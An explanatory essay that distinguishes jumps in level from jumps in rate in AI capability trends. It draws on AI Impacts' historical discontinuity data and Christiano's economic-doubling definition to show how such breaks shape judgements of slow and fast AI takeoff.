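# Jumps in level and jumps in rate: how to define a discontinuity in AI takeoff

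## What a jump in level and a jump in rate are

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or transforms the economy. Researchers disagree about how long that period will last and how much warning will come before it, and much of the evidence they debate consists of charts of AI ability over time. Progress on these charts can depart from its earlier trend in two ways. A jump in level is a sudden, one-time gain in ability, after which growth continues at the old pace. A jump in rate is a change in the pace of growth, with no sudden gain at that moment. Writers on AI often call both a "discontinuity". A jump in level looks more dramatic at first, but a jump in rate of any size, if it lasts, eventually adds more ability than a jump in level of any size.

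### Takeoff, metrics and trends

The idea of a takeoff rests on a feedback loop in which AI companies use AI systems to write software, including software for the next AI system. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, supposes that Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, does 1% of the work of creating a new AI. A more advanced system might do 5% or 50%, and a system that can do anything humans do could by definition do all of it. Each increase in that share brings the next system sooner. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level from how quickly its impact on the world grows over the same period. These two speeds are easily confused, and either could depart from its past trend. Most of the disputed charts show capability.

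A capability metric is any number that people use to track how able AI systems are. Two common ones are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the ECI, which combines many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single score for each model. The evaluator METR publishes the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. The level of a metric is its value at a given time. Its rate is how fast the level is changing, which is the slope on a chart.

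People extrapolate these numbers because no theory predicts how capable next year's systems will be, and past progress has often been regular enough to support a first guess. Martin (2020) suggests a reason for this regularity in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*. Nearly every technology consists of many smaller innovations, and engineers can usually get fairly good results with some of them missing. So if they can do something well in one year, they can usually do it slightly less well in 0.9 years. Overall progress is therefore steady, even though individual inventions may go abruptly from not working to working.

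The trend is the curve that an analyst fits to past data and extends forward. A break is any sudden departure from it, in level, in rate or in both. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (Barnett, 2019) defines a continuous takeoff as one in which AI develops roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress, and no single project gets far ahead of everything before it. Under this definition, a continuous takeoff can be fast. Barnett's example is the GAN, an early kind of image generator. GANs produced low-quality black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018, through a series of papers that each improved a little on the last.

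Choosing the curve takes judgement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which explains how that research group looked for sudden advances in the history of technology, gives the example of a trend that is basically flat from 1900 until 1967 and steep afterwards. To judge a data point from 1992, the group might take the old rate to be linear progress since 1967 rather than exponential progress since 1900. This choice can determine whether the gain in 1992 counts as a discontinuity.

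### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. An index that grows linearly might be 100, 110, 120 and 130 in successive years. The formula is y = a + bt, where a is the starting level, b is the gain per year and t is the number of years since the start.

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period. Suppose the tasks that AI can complete take a person 1 minute in the first year, then 2, 4, 8 and 16. On an ordinary chart this curve steepens every year, although the process behind it has not changed. A logarithmic scale removes this effect by giving equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 to 16. In base 2, the logarithms of the five values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which lie on a straight line. More generally, if a quantity x starts at x₀ and doubles every D years, then after t years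 x = x₀ · 2^(t/D), so log₂ x = log₂ x₀ + t/D. This is a straight line in t with a slope of 1/D.

This is why Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting any lines. The ECI doesn't need this step because it already rises in a nearly straight line. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* treats the two graphs as essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis.

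Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth because its doubling times keep shrinking. The curve 1/(16 − t) first doubles after eight years, then after another four, two and one, and it approaches infinity at year 16. Its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its level, so it bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. No physical quantity reaches infinity, so even a hyperbola that fits the past well must fail before the year in which it would become infinite.

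The choice among these shapes can determine whether progress looks discontinuous, as the sizes of British warships show. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships of the line between 1637 and 1876 contains eleven sudden advances worth ten to a hundred years of earlier progress, if one expects linear or exponential growth. But a hyperbola can fit the same records with no advance of more than ten years. That hyperbola reaches infinite ship size in the late 1860s, though AI Impacts had the impression that not much happened for a while after that.

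### One equation for both breaks

Take a metric whose trend is a straight line, on an ordinary scale or a logarithmic one, and let its course change at time T. Before T,

y(t) = a + bt

and from T onward,

y(t) = a + bt + J + d(t − T).

The symbols mean the following:

- y(t) is the level of the metric at time t.
- a is the level at the start, when t = 0.
- b is the old rate, in points per year.
- T is the date of the break.
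- J is the level jump, in points, which arrives all at once at T and stays.
- d is the change in rate, in points per year, which acts from T onward.

The last term multiplies d by the time since the break, so it is zero at T. The gap between the new course and the old trend is therefore J at the break, and any later widening comes from d.

Health researchers use the same equation to estimate how a new policy changed an outcome they were already recording. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, fitted it to 190 published data sets, adding an error term for the scatter of real measurements around the line. They use the old trend, extended past the interruption, to represent what would have happened without it. A health researcher usually knows the day the policy began, but an analyst of AI progress often also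 has to find T in the data, using statistical tests.

When J is positive and d is zero, the break is a pure level jump. The new line runs parallel to the old one and stays J points above it. Dividing the jump by the old rate gives its size in years of progress, J/b, which is how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain. By this measure, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the 2007 advance in computer chess at a bit over five years.

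When J is zero and d is positive, the break is a pure rate jump, and the line has a kink at T but no gap. The natural measure of the jump's size is the slope ratio, (b + d)/b, which is the new rate divided by the old. Years of progress and slope ratios are different kinds of quantity, so whether a five-year jump in level is bigger than a doubling of the rate depends on the date at which they are compared.

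On a logarithmic scale, a level jump multiplies the underlying quantity once (in base 2, J = 1 doubles it), and a rate jump shortens the doubling time. AI Impacts found that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press, a slope ratio of about 2.4.

Real discontinuities often combine a jump in level with a jump in rate. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance when cold enough, and for decades the highest temperature at which any known material did so rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic known as YBa₂Cu₃O₇ beat that trend by roughly 57 kelvin, or 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts reports that the rate also rose with that material, to 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the earlier rate. Of the 38 technological trends the group studied, 15 showed a relatively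 sharp change of rate at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump in level. The group had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps in level, and it describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds up, a jump in level is some evidence that faster progress will follow. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, showed both a one-off gain over other models and a steeper trend.

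Smooth acceleration can be described without J or d. The rate rises gradually, so one curve fits the data before and after any date. The simplest case is y = a + bt + ct², whose slope, b + 2ct, rises a little every day. A feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research could produce such a curve. AI Impacts says this loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. It adds that if growth became fast enough, soon enough, it would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

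The distinction entered the AI debate through a long argument, dating back to 2008, over whether takeoff would be sudden. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) reopened that argument by making the case for a gradual takeoff. Christiano described AI as a faster step in hyperbolic growth that is already under way, "not a discontinuity (or even a discontinuity in rate)". In 2020 Martin quoted that remark and used it to define AI progress as discontinuous if there is a jump in either capability or its rate of change.

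### Two worlds that look alike after a year

Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 10 points a year. In world A, the index jumps by 10 points at time T and then resumes its old rate, so J = 10, d = 0, and the jump equals one year of progress at that rate. In world B, the rate doubles at time T without a jump in level, so J = 0, d = 10, and the slope ratio is 2. The table gives the gain in points since just before the break.

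| Years after the break | Old trend | World A (leap) | World B (doubled rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

World A is ahead for the first year. At the end of that year both worlds are up 20 points, and after three years world A is up 40 and world B is up 60. World B catches up when the extra gains from its faster rate equal the size of world A's leap, that is, when d(t − T) = J, which happens J/d years after the break. A leap three times as large would keep world A ahead for three years. World A stays one year ahead of the old trend, while world B is one year ahead of it after one year and three years ahead after three.

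Someone who measured the index only at the end of the first year would find 20 points in either case and could not tell which case it was. A more accurate measurement would not help. As *The performance of interrupted time series designs* points out, a single point does not determine a slope, so estimating a change of slope takes at least two measurements after the break.

AI analysts faced this problem in 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview appeared well ahead of trend on the company's own version of the ECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether the model was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Benjamin Todd gave much the same two readings in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and noted that Mythos was only one data point.

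Smooth acceleration can look like world B too. Suppose the rate is 10 points a year at time T and climbs steadily to 30 points a year three years later. The index also ends up 60 points higher, but it gains only about 13 points in the first year, and by the end it is rising 1.5 times as fast as in world B. Telling the two curves apart would take a few measurements between the start and the end of the three years, because the curves match at both of those points.

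### Sudden on what time scale?

The equation treats a jump in level as instantaneous, but no measurable change is, so in practice a jump in level is a burst of fast progress too short for the measurements to resolve. Suppose the ten extra points of world A arrive over two months. The index then climbs at 70 points a year for those two months, seven times its usual rate, before dropping back to 10. An analyst with weekly data would record two jumps in rate, one up and one down, while an analyst with yearly data would record a jump in level.

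Data on AI are sparse in this way because a metric moves only when a developer releases a model. In a daily plot of the best score so far, each new record appears as a jump, even if it is exactly on trend. A jump counts as a break only if it lands clearly above where the trend would have been by that date. Progress can also look faster simply because companies release models more often. Epoch AI therefore prepared its data in several ways. One version carried the best score forward each day until a better model came out, and another drew straight lines between successive records. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

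Martin notes that world economic output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, which makes the Industrial Revolution part of a single accelerating trend. On a scale of millennia, the same event seems sudden. Economic historians have not settled which picture is better. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel weighs the hyperbola against the hypothesis that the growth rate went through a kind of step change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. In the terms used here, he compares smooth acceleration with a rate jump that took centuries. He also spends much of his effort on how well anyone can estimate historical growth rates, since the argument depends so much on the oldest data.

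One reader of Martin's essay concluded from cases like this that continuity comes from how people fill in the details and is not a property of the world. The reader argued that every physical process is continuous if examined closely enough, while the passage from pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instant on a long enough timescale. Martin conceded that the description is vague and high-level. He replied that the useful question is whether events continue an existing trend, and that the distinction is more useful for prediction than for interpreting the past.

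The reader is right that the word "sudden" has no meaning until someone attaches a period to it, but most of the objection doesn't apply to a claim that specifies its terms. Two people with the same data can check the claim that "the ECI gained more than a year of progress within three months, compared with a straight line through the previous two years", whereas "AI progress jumped" is hard to test. The right period depends on the purpose. For a company that needs several weeks to test a new model before release, a two-week burst is a jump, however gradual it might look on closer inspection.

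### From a jump in research speed to a jump in capability

Whether a jump is in level or in rate also depends on which quantity is charted. If a car suddenly goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour, a chart of its speed shows a jump in level. A chart of the distance it has travelled shows a jump in rate, because the distance starts growing twice as fast but doesn't itself jump.

Research speed and AI capability can be related in the same way. Let R be the speed of AI research, and suppose the slope of capability y at any time is kR, where k is a constant. If R steps up once and stays there, the slope of y does too, so a level jump in research speed produces a rate jump in capability. If R climbs gradually, perhaps because each new model helps a little more with the research, capability accelerates smoothly. If R has a rate jump at T, the capability curve begins to bend there but doesn't jump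 in level or rate.

Todd uses estimates from 2026 to convert a gain in researchers' productivity into a gain in the rate of AI progress. Anthropic's staff had reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive, which Todd thought was much too high. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 times. AI progress also depends on other inputs, above all computing power, which better tools for researchers do not increase. Todd therefore estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in productivity raises the overall rate of AI progress only about 1.2-fold. Anthropic itself estimates that even a fourfold gain would less than double the rate.

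On the index from the earlier example, a rate 1.2 times the old one means 12 points a year instead of 10, so d = 2. The extra 2 points a year would take five years to add up to the 10 points that world A gained at once. A jump that feels large to the researchers can therefore be a small kink in the capability curve that stays hard to see for a long time.

For some other inputs, such as the computing power used in training, a jump in level causes only a jump in the level of capability. If a company spends far more than usual on one training run, that model scores above trend, but the spending does not by itself make the next model improve any faster. Todd listed an unusually large training run among the likelier explanations for Mythos, partly because the model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. If that explanation is right, Anthropic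 got future capability gains early and could not keep up the same pace of increase.

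## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

Between 2015 and 2020, researchers at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden advances and expressed the size of each one in years of earlier progress. They wanted a baseline estimate of how likely a jump in AI was, which evidence specific to AI could then raise or lower. If large jumps were common in other technologies, one in AI would be less surprising. Their calculation suits jumps in level but gives erratic results for jumps in rate, because the answer then depends on how often people happened to take measurements.

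### The calculation

A search usually began with a technology that someone believed had arrived suddenly, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. The researchers then looked for a metric that the technology should have affected, and there were always several. For a cotton gin, AI Impacts lists the amount of cotton a worker ginned per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton and the number of injuries, among others. The researchers chose largely according to which data they could find.

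At each point in the data, they next asked how fast the metric had been rising until then. They decided whether the record so far looked linear or exponential and when the current trend had begun, and they took the average rate between the first and last points of that stretch. Dividing the newest gain by this rate converts it into years of progress. Some of those years really had gone by, so the researchers subtracted them:

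discontinuity = (new level − last level) / previous rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

On a chart, the size of the jump is the horizontal distance from the new point to the later date at which the old trend would have reached the same height. Catching up to the old trend therefore does not count. If a metric stays flat for a century and then rises to the old trend in one step, the discontinuity is zero.

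The researchers counted a jump as a discontinuity if it exceeded ten years of earlier progress, and called it large if it reached 100. Many discontinuities were unremarkable because the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to extrapolate with confidence. For instance, two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but this could easily be due to ignorance of earlier machines. A researcher therefore judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from an established trend, and those that did were labeled "robust".

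### What the search found

The project examined 38 trends (37 in one of its write-ups) in about 21 areas of technology. AI Impacts reports ten events that produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century in at least one metric, and 53 others that produced smaller or less robust ones. Because one event can affect several metrics, these 63 events account for 88 discontinuities, of which only 20 were robust.

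Nuclear weapons are among the ten. Weight for weight, the gunpowder of the year 800 was about half as powerful as TNT, and the best explosive of 1942 was about 1.85 times as powerful. That is 1.9 doublings in 1,142 years, or one every 600 years. The bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That took a little over 11 more doublings, which would have taken nearly 7,000 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also tries other trends and still gets more than 3,000 years. However, it finds no clear advance in explosive power per dollar. An early atomic bomb cost roughly $17,000 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars and excluding development, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,000.

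The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, was about 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a short message. Until then, messages went by ship, which took more than a week. The cable failed after about a month, and its replacement in 1866 was so much faster that it created a further discontinuity of 1,335 years.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the speed of crossing 351 years ahead of its trend. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, and more quickly than ships had, but they could not affect this record until one could fly the whole distance. In 1957, the intercontinental missile caused a similar discontinuity, of about 500 years, in the speed of delivering a weapon across the ocean. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, someone who saw rocket speeds climbing faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted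 that jump. In both cases, a metric that tracks the best of any technology jumped when a new, steadily improving technology first became able to cross the ocean.

The collection included two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and accuracy in an image-recognition contest. Neither contained a discontinuity equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The neural network AlexNet won that contest in 2012 with accuracy only a few years ahead of the previous trend, which was two years long.

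Large robust discontinuities appeared in 12 of the 38 trends. An average trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, yet these discontinuities accounted for about 14% of all progress.

These frequencies are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for abrupt cases. The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions, partly by asking on social media and searching for images of abrupt graphs. Discover reported that the researchers offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts therefore treats its count as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. It may also have missed some jumps, since it studied several trends over limited periods.

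Discontinuities were also more common in metrics that described a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 metrics averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A combined index of AI ability such as the ECI is meant to capture overall performance, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for such an index.

### How a jump in rate looks in the data

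Suppose a trend speeds up without any leap, right after a measurement. By the next measurement the metric has gained more than the old rate allows, and the calculation converts the excess into years. The result is

discontinuity = (slope ratio − 1) × years between measurements

so the same event gets a different size depending on the spacing of the data. The table works this out for a trend of 2 units a year that becomes 20, a slope ratio of 10.

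| Years between measurements | Gain in units | Worth in years at the old rate | Discontinuity in years | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 9 | not counted |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 18 | counted |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 45 | counted |
| 12 | 240 | 120 | 108 | counted as large |

An analyst with yearly data would miss this tenfold acceleration, while one with data every five years would record a 45-year jump in level that never happened. A doubling of the rate is even harder to detect, because the discontinuity then equals the gap between measurements and counts only when that gap exceeds ten years.

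In such cases, AI Impacts kept the old trend after one discontinuity, but after two in a row it concluded that a faster period had begun and started a new trend at the third point. If the slow trend in the five-yearly data had lasted 20 years, the first fast measurement would be 45 years ahead. Including that measurement would raise the average from 2 units a year to 5.6, so the next gain of 100 units would be only 13 years ahead. At the third point the new trend would take over and the gap would disappear, so a single lasting change of pace would count as two discontinuities followed by normal progress.

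Something like this happened with the data on book production in Western Europe, which come at intervals of 50 or 100 years. The faster growth after the printing press (a slope ratio of about 2.4) would by itself produce a discontinuity of about 140 years if measurements were a century apart. The arithmetic alone would have been misleading here, because the researchers measured two discontinuities of more than 100 years in this period. They judged neither robust, and AI Impacts concluded that the clearer effect of the press was faster growth.

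The land speed record shows the opposite error. AI Impacts notes that the record plateaued for 24 years from 1939. Jet-propelled cars then arrived, and the rate of increase went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, a slope ratio of about 90. Yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it treated the whole history as one linear trend, because the new records followed each other so closely that none was far ahead of the last. When it divided the history into several linear trends, it found four discontinuities, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. It considered the distinct changes in rate the more basic fact.

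### Do jumps in level and rate come together?

The project also noted which trends changed pace abruptly, how fast they grew before and after, and whether the change coincided with a discontinuity. Five examples appear below.

| Trend | Rate before | Rate after | Slope ratio | Discontinuity around the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record, 1964 | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | about 90 | none over 10 years on a single trend |
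| Airspeed record, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 | 19 years |
| Highest superconducting temperature, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 | 140 years |
| Brightest artificial light, 1943 | 0.4% a year | 190% a year | over 100 | about 1,000 years |
| Book production, after the printing press | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years | 2.4 | two of over 100 years |

The figures for light come from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* (2020). The project's blog post gives the later growth as 90% a year, but the ratio of the slopes on a logarithmic scale is more than 100 with either figure.

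Rate changes overlapped with discontinuities in 14 of 15 trends. This is weaker evidence that the two kinds of jump go together than it seems, because when measurements are far apart, a jump in rate creates a discontinuity even without a jump in level. Some of the 14 may therefore be single events that the researchers counted twice.

The data on superconductors are good enough to separate a jump in level from a jump in rate. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record rises from 35 kelvin in 1986 to 93 in 1987, a gain of 58 kelvin. By 1993 it had passed 130, a rise of about 6 kelvin a year after the leap. Even if that faster rate had begun right after the 1986 record, it would explain only about 6 of the 58 kelvin. The rest was a jump in level, and the faster pace after 1987 was a jump in rate.

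The jump in the airspeed record was also mostly a jump in level. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, beat the trend by 19 years, or about 300 miles per hour at the old rate of 16 a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts the new rate at 129 a year. The previous record was less than a year old, so the faster rate could account for at most 113 (129 minus 16) of the 300 miles per hour. For books, the change in rate may explain most of the measured jump. Counting how often jumps in level and rate coincide treats all these cases alike, so the count shows that large discontinuities often involve both kinds of jump, but not how often.

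Another pattern in the data has the same ambiguity. Ten of the trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten contained discontinuities. The 20 trends that kept one shape throughout were about half as likely to contain any. This could be because changes of pace registered as discontinuities, or because a large jump made a linear trend start to look exponential.

AI Impacts left open whether the apparently abrupt changes in rate were really abrupt or built up slowly, which would make them smooth acceleration rather than rate jumps. It also left open whether a discontinuity in the rate matters differently from a discontinuity in the level.

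### Disputes over the trend

Every figure in years depends on the curve that the researchers extended. They assumed that a trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases, and did not generally search for a better fit. A different curve sometimes gives a different answer. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, using warships as a stand-in for ships in general. It was only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola that fits the warships better.

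The smaller figure is weak evidence that the jump was small, because that hyperbola becomes infinite about a decade after the ship's launch. A ship of any size would therefore have been at most about a decade early. Years of progress stop being a useful measure of a jump's size as a hyperbolic trend nears the date when it becomes infinite.

The choice of curve greatly changes the size of the atomic bomb's jump, but the bomb counts as a discontinuity either way. A straight line through the same two early explosives would put the bomb almost four million years ahead of the trend instead of 7,000. The choice matters most when a jump is close to the threshold for a discontinuity, or when the earlier trend was already curving.

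Another weakness is that the researchers decided by eye where a trend began and which departures were robust, and someone else might have decided differently. They also measured the old rate from the end points of a stretch, so one odd value at either end could distort it. They argue that the end points are a fair guide to the rate because they chose each stretch for looking regular. AI Impacts acknowledges that the data probably contain many minor errors. Katja Grace, one of the project's main authors, thought that further checking might change the list of ten events by one or two, and said she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three. That is a reasonable defence of the main result, since a jump of several centuries can still be large despite a good deal of error. It doesn't cover the changes in growth rate, which Grace counted "at a glance".

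The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs on the Elo scale, which scores players by their results against one another. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best rating rises in a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018, apart from a discontinuity in 2008 equal to four years of earlier progress. (AI Impacts' previous estimate of a bit over five years, for 2007, seems to concern the same advance.) Part of the jump came from hardware, because the association moved some programs to a much faster computer at about the time that a new version of the program Rybka took the lead.

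One reader of the project's work could not tell whether this jump was linear or exponential, or whether it had brought machines a little or a lot closer to general intelligence. Another replied that a jump consists of two points, and any kind of curve can pass through two points. The first reader explained that the question was mostly about the trend around the jump. A jump on an exponential trend adds to growth that people already tend to underestimate, whereas one on a linear trend surprises them once.

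Much of this confusion comes from the vertical axis. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points always means an expected score ten times the opponent's, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential curve in the ratio of expected scores. Redrawing the chart in those ratios would stretch it vertically without moving any point left or right, so the jump would still equal four years of earlier progress. That number would change only if we extended the earlier trend with a different curve. The reader's other question is still open, because a number of years does not measure how much the extra ability is worth.

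Other readers objected to using the same thresholds for every technology. Ten years of progress may be a small step in a slow field, but it is a thousandfold gain in a metric that doubles every year. One reader suspected that AlexNet would qualify as a discontinuity if the project measured time against the general pace of technology instead of the calendar. But calendar years are better for measuring how much preparation time a jump removes, because laws and safety tests take months or years however fast the technology moves. It would be better to keep calendar years and lower the threshold. In the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, eight months of progress in two months would be a discontinuity of six months, a twentieth of the ten-year minimum that AI Impacts used.

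## How slow and fast takeoff are defined, and what world output shows

Writers on AI use "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" in several senses, few of which depend on whether progress jumps. Some senses refer to the calendar time between two levels of AI ability, some to the growth of the world economy, and some to whether AI stays on its earlier trend. So a takeoff can be slow in one sense and fast in another.

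One common definition of slow and fast takeoff, Christiano's, uses the doubling times of world output. Estimates of world output go back many thousands of years, so researchers can apply the definition to past growth, including the Industrial Revolution, the best-known candidate for a jump in rate.

### Calendar time, growth and trend

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines takeoff speed by calendar time. The takeoff begins when a system is roughly at human level and ends when AI is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. As Barnett explains in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to give governments time to react and engineers time to test each system before building a stronger one. Some critics would rather compare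 the takeoff's length with the work needed to make AI safe, though that is harder to measure.

The length of a takeoff doesn't determine its shape. A two-year takeoff could be a steady climb, or it could be 23 months of little progress followed by a sudden jump. Martin finds two breaks in a diagram from Bostrom's book, both of them jumps in rate. In the diagram, ability rises at a fairly constant rate until human level, where AI begins to improve itself and the rate jumps. The rate jumps again where AI starts to do most of the work of improving itself.

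Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. He uses output because he considers it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. Tobias Baumann, another writer in Barnett's catalogue, would instead track how quickly AI's share of economic activity rises.

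Barnett's own term, continuous takeoff, means that AI stays roughly on its past trend. Some of his readers preferred "gradual", because a curve can be mathematically continuous and still rise almost vertically. A harder problem is that the definition depends on which past trend is used. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so anyone who extrapolated from the eighteenth would have been badly wrong about the nineteenth. Martin's definition, which counts jumps in rate as well as in level, has the same problem.

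Breaks, steepness and calendar time matter for different reasons. A sudden break might warn people that something has changed, though perhaps too late to help, while a long, gradual rise might never alarm anyone. Calendar time determines how long people have to respond.

A takeoff can be steep and short without a discontinuity. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes one such forecast, by the researcher Tom Davidson. He expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

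Christiano's remark that AI would bring no discontinuity, even in rate, describes hyperbolic growth. The growth rate of a hyperbolic economy depends on its size, and its size increases continuously, so the growth rate passes through every value between, say, 3% and 100% a year.

### Four imaginary economies

The word "before" in Christiano's definition needs a precise reading. If output has been growing by 3% a year and suddenly starts to double every year, the first one-year doubling finishes twelve months after the switch. But output also doubles over the four years that end ten and a half months after the switch, which contain about three years of slow growth and most of a year of fast growth. If the four-year doubling only had to finish first, this takeoff would count as slow, and so would almost any other in an economy that never shrinks.

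The definition is more useful if the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. Kokotajlo, who tested the definition on historical data for AI Impacts, read it this way. The table applies this reading to four imaginary economies.

| Growth of world output | Break | First four-year doubling ends | First one-year doubling begins | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive doublings take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years | none | year 28 | year 30 | slow |
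| 3% a year, then 100% a year | one rate jump | 10 months after the switch | at the switch | fast |
| 3% a year, then 25% for five years, then 100% | two rate jumps | 3 years after the first switch | 5 years after the first switch | slow |
| 3% a year, a leap of 50% in one day, then 3% again | one level jump | never | never | neither |

The shrinking doubling times all come from a single hyperbola, 32/(32 − t), which has no break. The takeoff counts as slow under the definition, yet the one-year doubling starts only two years after the four-year doubling ends, and the curve would reach infinity a year after the one-year doubling ends.

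The sudden switch to 100% growth is a pure jump in rate. On a logarithmic scale, the line becomes about 23 times steeper. Output grew by less than 13% in the four years before the switch, so no four-year doubling came first.

With an intermediate period of 25% growth, the economy starts and finishes at the same rates as before, but the growth rate jumps twice instead of once. The takeoff is slow because the intermediate period is long enough, which requires about three years. If 25% growth lasted only two years, output would grow by only 66% in the best four-year period before the final jump, and the takeoff would be fast.

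The one-day leap is the most abrupt event in the table. At 3% a year, an economy needs almost 14 years to grow by half, so the leap would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. But output grows by only 69% over the four years around the leap. Because it never doubles within four years, Barnett would call this "no takeoff", his term for a future in which AI never brings very high growth rates. A one-day leap of 95% would count as a fast takeoff, even if the economy grew by 3% a year ever after, because output would double within a year with no four-year doubling before it.

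A takeoff can also be fast when the growth curve has no break. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If that fraction is one half, as in the table, the takeoff is slow. If it is less than a quarter, the takeoff is fast, because the one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling has ended.

Christiano's definition depends on whether the economy grows by about 19% a year or more for a few years, the rate that doubles output in four years, before it starts to double every year. That period matters because people would see AI changing the economy before the fastest growth arrived. The definition doesn't show whether growth contains a break, because a slow takeoff can include jumps in rate and a fast one can be smooth. It may also miss a large jump in level.

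### When AI is a small but fast-growing sector

The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* challenges the definition with another smooth case. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. AI could improve slowly and steadily for years while its share of output stayed too small to notice. By the time its effect on total output was visible, AI would be close to transforming the economy. Output might then double in one year without first having doubled over four years, which the definition counts as a fast takeoff.

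Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when human and AI output are each 1 unit. Over the next year AI output grows to 3 units, which raises the total from 2 to 4. Over the preceding four years, AI output rises from almost nothing to 1 unit, which nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. Total output therefore doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff just barely counts as slow.

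AI's contribution to growth in this model is about 2% in the first of those four years, then 7%, 20% and 50%, and 100% in the year after. Most people would call that sudden. If human output grows by 3% a year, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is an AI sector that grows about 3.2-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. A sector that quadruples every year produces a fast takeoff. Both sectors grow at a constant exponential rate, so neither has a break in its own growth.

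Christiano believed at the time that AI's economic output was growing more than threefold a year. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with almost all of it on scenarios close to the line between slow and fast. The real takeoff could be slower than in the model because people and AI may be worth more together than separately, factories and computers take time to build, and investment in AI cannot keep growing at its recent pace. It could also be faster, because AI companies might put much of their AI labour into AI research, which would speed up progress while AI was still a small part of the economy.

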